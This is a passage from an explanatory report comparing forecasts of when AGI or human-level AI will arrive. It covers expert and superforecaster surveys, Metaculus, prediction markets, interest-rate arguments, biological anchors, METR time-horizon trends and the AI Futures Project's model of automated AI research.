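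The institute corrected its report by 2 December 2025, after a blogger known as titotal also raised the issue. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The post's other complaint was that the question had no stagnation option and that even its slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. A panelist who expected little progress had to choose "slow", and the ambitious scenarios might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Measuring the size of the effect would require a second version of the question with a true stagnation scenario.

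### The forecasts of spring 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI and again relied on the panel's judgment to settle the question. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This wording avoids confusing a probability with an expected share of votes. The median was 80% in both groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the results describes AGI in two ways. The main text sets the threshold at the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation and limits the cost. A footnote describes a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote requires higher performance, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. Panelists probably read something closer to the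 main text's version, because it has the exact thresholds that a forecasting question needs. If they read the footnote's version, the dates below are forecasts for a somewhat different event.

Panelists next forecast when the majority verdict would come, assuming it would come before 2100. The middle column below shows the median expert's answers. Multiplying them by 80% gives forecasts that don't depend on that assumption.

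| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so assuming a straight line between those points, it reaches 62.5% in 2057.

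The accuracy of this approximation depends on how each panelist's two answers are related. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does arrive before 2100, at 70%, 50% and 20%, respectively. Multiplying each panelist's two answers gives unconditional chances for 2050 of about 67%, 40% and 8%. The median is 40%, which equals the product of the two medians (80% × 50%).

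If the first set of answers stays the same but the second is reordered to 20%, 70% and 50%, the two medians are still 80% and 50%. The unconditional chances, however, become 19%, 56% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The shortcut is accurate if the people most confident in AGI are also those who expect it soonest. That seems likely, but checking it would require the individual answers.

The 2057 date for even odds is 15 years later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though HLMI is the harder target. The wording may well be the reason, since LEAP's definition refers to occupations, as does the AI Impacts question that drew much later dates. Panelists also spend more time on each question, which could make them think of more obstacles. Profession is unlikely to explain the gap, because it made little difference in LEAP's first surveys.

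Asking for the panel's verdict may also add delay, because a system could meet the definition months or years before most of the panel has tested it and agreed. Some people will decide too early, like the Cybernews respondents who said AGI already existed. The institute has promised only three years of surveys, so the question can be settled only if someone keeps the panel going or assembles a similar one.

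#### How the two groups came together

Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts for AGI differed in 2022 but had converged by 2026. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, while the median expert gave it 45.5%. In 2026 superforecasters put the chance at a little over 40%, with a conditional median of 2047, and experts put it at about 40%. For AGI by 2100, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 75% to 80% and the experts' fell from 85% to 80%.

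Most of that probably comes from superforecasters changing their minds after 2022, since "superforecaster" means the same thing in both projects. The experts' 2022 figure came from at most 15 people, many of whom belonged to an unusually worried group, and the 2026 figure comes from a much broader set of professions, so the change doesn't show that experts lost confidence. The two projects also used different definitions and judges, so precise comparisons are unreliable.

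In the same survey, superforecasters expected faster progress over the next few years than experts did. The survey measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The actual figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

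#### What changed in nine months

LEAP has asked for AGI dates only once, so it can't yet show how those forecasts are changing. It has repeated a broader question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answer by dividing their probability among the levels of the technological Richter scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events on the scale of the rise of humans.

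In spring 2026 experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, while superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The experts' combined figure for levels 9 and 10 had risen only three points, from 32% in the first survey in summer 2025 to 35%.

To measure the change, the institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters. It calculated each person's expected level by multiplying every level by the probability that person gave it and adding up the results.

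| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the same people responded each time, a change in who responded can't explain the rise, as it might for the AI Impacts surveys. The average changes were small, but about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. A full level is a large change because the scale is roughly logarithmic.

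The superforecasters changed their views about twice as much as the experts did, and ended up close to them. In summer 2025, the largest group of superforecasters, 38%, thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade. By spring 2026, their most common choice was a technology of the century, at 43%. The share of experts who chose a technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%.

Forecasters could raise their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 without predicting AGI any sooner, since existing systems could reach more people than expected without becoming much more capable. But it would be odd to do so without at least reconsidering their date for AGI.

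#### A date that governments could delay

The spring 2026 figures appear to be LEAP's latest on AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June and covered catastrophes and other harms. That survey still has some bearing on AGI dates. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and experts gave 75% by 2034.

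LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, so one that a government kept off the market would not count. A forecaster who expects the technology in 2045, followed by a five-year ban on selling it, should answer 2050. The ban would not delay the forecaster's date for HLMI.

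## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

On a forecasting platform, anyone can enter or change a forecast at any time, so the published date follows the news much more closely than a survey does. The best-known platform for AI dates is Metaculus, where people forecast for points, not money. In March 2026, the median forecast on its stricter AGI question was September 2032, nearly ten years before AI researchers' date for HLMI.

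### How 1,800 forecasts become one

Metaculus forecasters don't name a single year. They use sliders to draw a whole probability curve over dates, and they can replace it whenever they like. Metaculus keeps each person's latest curve and numbers the curves from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest. Curve number n gets a weight proportional to

e^√n

and the community forecast is the weighted average of all the curves. AI Impacts averages its respondents' curves too, but gives everyone the same weight.

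These weights fall off steeply. With 1,800 forecasters, the 85 who updated last hold about 65% of the total weight, and someone who entered a forecast years ago and never updated it has almost none. The median therefore reflects the views of fewer people than the number of forecasters shown beside it.

### The two lists of tests

Metaculus introduces its question on weakly general AI by noting that forecasts in expert surveys vary widely. In one survey, the middle half of the probability ran from 2040 to well past 2100. Both Metaculus questions use four tests to try to make the forecasts specific.

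| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in each subject, on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems, on the first attempt |
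| Action | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people |

The Decoder reports that the system must also be able to explain what it is doing, which rules out a bundle of separate programs. In the strong question's Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions chosen to expose the machine. For the robotics test, the builders may give the system whatever arms and hands it needs, and one successful demonstration is enough.

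The complaint by 80,000 Hours that the strong list is too lax has some support. Leading models averaged above 90% on the knowledge test in 2024 but could not replace many professionals, and being able to build one model car falls far short of being able to do plumbing or nursing. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the play-money platform Manifold, traders put a 76% chance on the strong question being too weak to identify real AGI. Only seven people had traded in that market, so the figure is closer to a small poll than a forecast.

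The list could also be too strict, and not only because of the robotics test. A system that outperforms people at every desk job might fail the Turing test because it answers too quickly, knows too much, or has been trained to admit that it is an AI. Somebody also has to organise a two-hour test with skilled judges, and the Loebner Prize, the contest that the weak question uses as its standard, last ran in 2019. Problems like these could move the date by several years in either direction, which matters a lot for a median in the early 2030s but very little for the probability by 2100.

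### From 50 years away to about seven

In 2020 the community median for the strong question was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The table shows later readings from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), from the weak question by Anthony (2020), which also displays the strong question's forecast, and from Longterm Wiki, which recorded the last reading. Two readings have no exact date, but we can place them in order because the number of forecasters grew over time.

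| Reading | Forecasters | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before early 2025 | 1,421 | June 2027 | November 2031 | April 2042 |
| Early 2025 | 1,499 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Between early 2025 and October 2025 | 1,741 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| End of October 2025 | about 1,800 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| 15 March 2026 | about 1,800 | | September 2032 | |

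The median forecast date moved about 40 years earlier in the first five years, then more than three years later during 2025. Because the date moved back by more than the year that passed, the forecast wait grew from about five years to more than seven and a half. By March 2026, the median had moved nine months earlier.

In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, compared the forecast dates published by well-known individual forecasters. Most moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

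The March median is probably out of date as of December 2026. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed the work. They had shortened their forecasts because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Metaculus forecasters read the same news, so their median has probably moved earlier too.

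Two figures from the reading with 1,741 forecasters give a rough probability for 2100: 25% of the probability fell after December 2041 and 1.4% after 2199. If the yearly chance is constant over those 158 years, the probability left at the end of 2100, 59 years in, is

25% × (1.4 / 25)^(59/158) ≈ 8.5%

That gives about 91% by 2100. If the yearly chance instead falls over time, the estimate is about 96%. Both estimates are well above the 80% from LEAP's experts and superforecasters.

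Manifold's copy of the strong question supports the same conclusion, though only 23 people had traded on it. Their average date was 2036, on a scale that ends at 2100 (Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*). With that average, the chance of 2100 or later could be at most 17%, even if all the remaining probability were on 2023.

### Who takes part

Anyone can open a Metaculus account, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who forecast AGI there are unusually interested in AI. Such people probably expect AGI sooner than others do. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which may add to the bias because people who follow AI closely have more reasons to update theirs.

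The forecasts may also rest on little research. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gives little weight to Metaculus on AI because the site rewards people for making quick forecasts on many questions. The group guesses that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there have done at least as much preparation as reading one long report on the subject.

The effect of self-selection on the forecast date is hard to measure. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century, which is about 15 years later than Metaculus. But LEAP's definition of AGI is much harder to meet than Metaculus's four tests, even though one of them involves a robot, and this difference could account for the whole gap.

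### Samotsvety

Samotsvety's members have good track records. According to the group's *Team achievements*, it came first in a US forecasting tournament, now called INFER, in 2020 and 2021, and in 2021 it also beat the tournament's paid forecasters by a wide margin. The members prepared for their AI forecasts by discussing a long report on AI risk over several weekly meetings.

In September 2022, 11 members of the group gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. The group leans towards effective altruism, so it also reported separate forecasts from the five members who had not been heavily involved in that movement before joining. They gave a 26% chance within 20 years and a 77% chance by 2100. If the movement's influence were inflating the group's forecast for 2100, these five members would probably have given a lower figure for that date than the whole group did.

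Eight Samotsvety members forecast again in January 2023, giving AGI an average probability of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety 2023). The average date by which they thought AGI was 50% likely was 2041. In September the group had put 32% on AGI by late 2042, so its odds for the early 2040s had risen by nearly 20 points in four months. The members cite more time to think and more experience with new AI systems. The definition had also changed. The old one required AI that transforms the world as much as cheap replacements for all human labor would, while the new one requires AI that passes a hard Turing test against a well-informed person with experts to consult. The new definition is probably easier to meet. It involves no robotics, although 80,000 Hours lists it as the same definition as Metaculus'.

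These figures are from January 2023, though some websites date them to 2026. In May 2026, Samotsvety's blog feed listed no newer AGI forecast.

The table gives five of the eight members' answers.

| Forecaster | 50% by | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2034 | 78% |
| F6 | 2035 | 80% |
| F5 | 2037 | 91% |
| F4 | 2039 | 93% |
| F9 | 2060 | 67% |

Of the eight forecasters, F1 has the earliest median but is less confident that AGI will arrive by 2100 than F4, whose median is five years later. F1 and F6 both think there is a 10% to 20% chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI from ever arriving, so neither named a year by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving. The group's published 90% date of 2164 is the average of the dates from the six who named one, so it is too early as a summary of all eight.

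Samotsvety may deserve more trust than other groups because its members combine forecasting skill with some knowledge of AI. But its track record consists mostly of questions that closed within a year, and skill at forecasting those hasn't carried over reliably to forecasting AI. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had.

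### The yearly AI forecasting survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey of forecasts about AI's progress over the coming year. Participants in the first round answered just before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. They also forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and their median answer was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

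The research group Epoch AI reports that half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030, which matches the median of 2030, and that 90% expected it by 2040. The 90% is a share of respondents, not the probability they gave to HLMI by 2040. AI Futures Project describes HLMI as AI that beats people at every cognitive task, but Epoch AI quotes AI Impacts' wording, which includes physical work. Epoch AI's version is more likely to be what respondents read, because it is a direct quotation.

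Two surveys may have asked about the same event within weeks of each other, yet their medians were 12 years apart, 2030 for AI Digest and 2042 for AI Impacts. AI Digest recruited its respondents through its newsletter and the social network X. About 27% had no professional or academic experience in AI, and another 58% had five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Part of the gap between the medians may come from whether the question asked for years or probabilities, and most of the rest is probably due to who answered.

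AI Futures Project points out that the respondents' one-year forecasts of benchmark scores were about right, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner, so the accuracy of these forecasts is no reason to prefer the earlier date.

### What a price can reveal

Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, let people bet real money on future events. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so a matching pair costs $1. If Yes costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to make 10 cents per contract, and buying pushes the price up. The price settles where buyers and sellers balance, so people read 30 cents as a 30% chance.

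This reading works well for an election next month and badly for distant events, because traders could be earning interest elsewhere. Imagine that in December 2026 everyone is certain AGI will not arrive by the end of 2030. A No contract is then a sure dollar in four years. If savings earn 4% a year, nobody should pay more for it than

1 / 1.04⁴ ≈ 85 cents

The price of Yes can therefore stay at 15 cents even if no trader believes the probability is 15%. An exchange can reduce this distortion by paying interest on money tied up in open bets, as Kalshi does.

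The problem is much worse for a contract on 2100. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 74 years is worth about 5.5 cents today. One trader certain of Yes and another certain of No would together offer 11 cents for a pair of contracts that costs a dollar, so they would never trade. Paying interest would make trade possible, but hardly anyone would have a reason to correct a wrong price. Someone who buys at 80 cents and rightly believes the chance is 90% earns an expected 12.5% on top of interest over 74 years, or about 0.16% a year. A 30-year-old buyer would be 104 when the contract paid out. The buyer could sell earlier, but the profit would then depend on what other traders think at the time.

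Skilled forecasters can do far better on questions that close soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a startup's founder says its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to less standard ones. Cheap AI forecasts of AGI dates could fill the gap that markets leave, but AI's track record, like Samotsvety's, is on short-range questions.

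### The argument from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that a much larger market already contains a forecast. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If investors expected transformative AI soon, whether it went well or badly, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

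r = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, g at 1.5% and δ at zero, r is 2.5%, roughly what 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid in 2025. If AI raised g to 10%, r would be 11%.

Suppose investors give probability *p* to that faster growth starting in ten years and lasting for the rest of the bond's life. The 30-year rate should then be

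−ln( p × e^(−2.45) + (1 − p) × e^(−0.75) ) / 30

| Investors' probability of fast growth from year ten | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 8.2% |

An interest rate near 2.5% is hard to reconcile with investors believing that explosive growth is more likely than not within a decade. They could still see a 10% chance of it, because that would change the rate by only 0.3 points, which ordinary uncertainty about impatience and growth could easily hide.

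The main reply is that bond prices reflect what investors believe, and most investors may not have thought much about AGI. The few who expect it could bet on higher rates, but they might lose money for years before other investors agreed. Even if they were right, much of the payoff would come when money was of little use to them, because everyone was either rich or dead. Chow and colleagues answer that such a trader profits as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be long before AGI. That is true, but the trade then depends on when opinion shifts, and few funds can wait ten years.

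Fear of AI could also hold rates down, because workers who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to save more. That would work against the effect in the formula.

Other investors are behaving as if AI will matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues treat capital spending on AI as a useful signal because the investors are risking their own money. But a data centre can pay for itself within a few years without any system reaching HLMI, so heavy spending is compatible with low interest rates. Neither is much evidence about 2100, since even a 30-year bond bought in 2026 matures in 2056.

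## Forecasts built from trends and models

A trend model calculates a date for human-level AI instead of collecting dates from people, as surveys, panels and markets do. Its builder picks something measurable, such as computing power, decides how much of it human-level AI would require, and works out when the trend will reach that amount. The date still depends on the builder's judgement about the inputs, but anyone can change an input and see how far the date moves.

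### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that forecast transformative AI from "biological anchors". These are estimates of the computation needed to train such a system, based on the human brain and its evolution.

The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns to work. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest, around 10⁴¹, is the computation performed by every nervous system in the history of evolution. Cotra put most weight on estimates in between, for using existing methods to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. These depend heavily on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Training could take up to a million times as much computation if feedback takes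 months, as it might for someone running a company, rather than minutes.

Cotra also estimated how much computation developers could afford over time. She assumed that chips would get cheaper, that better algorithms would need less computation for the same result, and that the largest training budget would grow until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. The forecast date for each anchor is the first year when developers can afford the computation it requires.

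A simplified version with round numbers shows how this works. Suppose the largest affordable training run in 2025 is worth 10²⁷ operations. Spending doubles every two years, and chips and algorithms each double in efficiency every two and a half years. Affordable computation then grows by 0.39 powers of ten a year, and if training requires R operations,

crossing year = 2025 + (log₁₀ R − 27) / 0.39

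A requirement of 10³⁴ gives 2043, and a requirement a thousand times smaller gives 2035.

Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible each seemed and kept 10% for the possibility that none of them was right. The result was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra has since moved to earlier dates. In August 2022 Cotra's personal median was 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, up from 15% in the original report. One reason was that Cotra had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research, which would probably be enough to start the wider transformation. In a late 2023 discussion, Cotra's median for AI able to do nearly all remote jobs was about 2036. By March 2026 Cotra, now at METR, had published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, about a forecast for the end of 2026 that already looked too low after roughly a month.

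The main objection to the 2020 model is that its anchors are arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is no guide to the amount a computer needs. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a brain comparison in 1988 to forecast a date of about 2010. Averaging several unreliable anchors doesn't produce a reliable forecast. Companies passed the lowest anchor in 2022 without producing transformative AI.

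This is a good objection to treating 2052 as a measurement. It weakens the broad conclusion less, because even a thousandfold error in the computation required would move the date by only about eight years if affordable computation grows this fast.

### Time horizons

Most recent models start from what AI can already do. METR measures this with the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of software and research tasks, the shortest of which take only seconds. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

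P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)ᵇ)

Here T is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the success rate is one half when T = H.

A horizon of 27 hours means that a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, counting only tasks like those in METR's set. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, but the model may finish much faster than a person. They also misread it as showing that the model can do anything a person can do in 27 hours.

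The original data showed the best horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, reaching about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes one doubling every 4.2 months, so the faster trend is roughly consistent with the March 2025 measurement.

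Time-horizon estimates are much less certain for long tasks than for short ones. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest, according to METR (2026). The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon today is half the published one, forecast dates become later by only one doubling time, or about four months.

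#### From a day of work to a year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. If the horizon is 27 hours in late November 2026, and d is the doubling time in months, the wait for a horizon of T hours is

d × log₂(T / 27)

| Horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
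| One working year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

If progress returned to the older, slower trend, AI would reach year-long tasks less than two years later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would also add a fairly short delay. If the horizon at 80% success is a fifth of the horizon at 50%, it reaches a working year 2.3 doublings later, which adds eight months on the fast trend and 16 on the slow one.

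*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, predicted that the slow trend would return in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster pace to companies' expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Once this training takes up a large share of a company's computing budget, the company can no longer expand it as quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November. A doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, the same rate the post measured early in 2026.

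#### What the software tasks leave out

An AI with a one-year time horizon on METR's tasks would still be some way from human-level work in every domain. Most of the tasks are in software, and a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task because it needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

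METR has started testing models on work that is harder to score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks too, though nobody has a comparable doubling time for them.

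Even in software, workplace tasks differ from test tasks, which come with complete instructions. An employee often has to find out what the boss wants and which colleague understands the old code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for its own researchers' tasks.

| Human time for the task | Agents' success in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
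| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses this data and similar figures from Google to argue that the famous charts are badly wrong about real work. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons calculated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and Naam says the gap is growing.

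How fast agents' time horizon is growing depends on the success rate one picks. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each month has only two data points, but they suggest that agents got much better at long tasks and stayed unreliable at short ones. The 80% figure is more relevant to whether agents can replace a worker outright.

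Even so, the gap may only delay the dates. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI, partly because METR times generally skilled people, while a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster. At one doubling every five months, closing a 12-fold gap would take about a year and a half.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up changed most forecasts in November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, with access to unreleased models' results, data on computing power and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for problems with the index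 itself, METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A 1.9-fold speed-up is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR gave much less weight to informal staff polls, in which some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. One person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company, partly because experiments still take computing time.

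There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. The index measures work that is easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that rising spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. However, METR, which saw the internal figures, was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

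Outsiders can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. If anything, METR's doubts make the admission more credible, but this number is a weak basis for such an important forecast.

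### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its model assumes that AI will learn to automate AI research before it can do most other work, and that this will speed up all later progress. The model has three main milestones.

- An Automated Coder is good enough at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.
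- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough at all of AI research that the company would rather fire its researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project explains that the forecasters start with METR's time horizons. They choose how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to get there. Once coding is automated, progress depends more on computing power for experiments and on research taste in choosing them. As AI gets better at research, effective compute grows faster, which improves the AI further. At 1.7 times the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes about seven months.

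#### How the dates moved

In *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose writer helped with the project, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was 2028 and some of the other authors expected it later.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. Much of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the coding. The group clarified in January 2026 how its forecasts had changed, then started moving them earlier again in April.

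| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone changes halfway down the table, and SAR is the harder one, so the shift after April was bigger than the years suggest.

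The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. From newer models and METR's new tasks, both forecasters concluded that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, not every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, which shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He based this change on how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed, which is reasonable but hard for anyone else to check. The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

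The August update changed little. Then METR published its findings on Anthropic. Under the most aggressive version of the model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded with several new calculations, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows the work.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| The main model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
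| Straight-line growth in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The forecast also gives a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. On many readings, TED-AI would surpass people across most domains, but HLMI also requires physical work.

The four methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent evidence, since most of them use data from one company over about a year. The first method has a further problem, because fewer than 4% of its model's simulations match what happened, and those few may match for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. It is striking that the December 2025 model moved to later dates largely because it allowed for less early speed-up, the very thing METR then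 reported.

Zvi thinks SAR in 2027 is a little less likely than not, and argues that people who had paid attention to what the companies were saying would have revised their views months earlier. In public remarks in November, quoted by Mother Jones, Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but also called for far more and better evidence.

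### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

The models so far extend their forecasts from software to other work by assuming that AI researchers' work is the key to the rest. Mertens and colleagues at MIT measured AI's performance across occupations more directly. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves, wrote realistic examples of them, and had 41 language models attempt the examples. People with experience in the job gave more than 60,000 ratings of the results. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

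Success fell surprisingly little as tasks got longer. With T as the human time in minutes, the curve for all models together is

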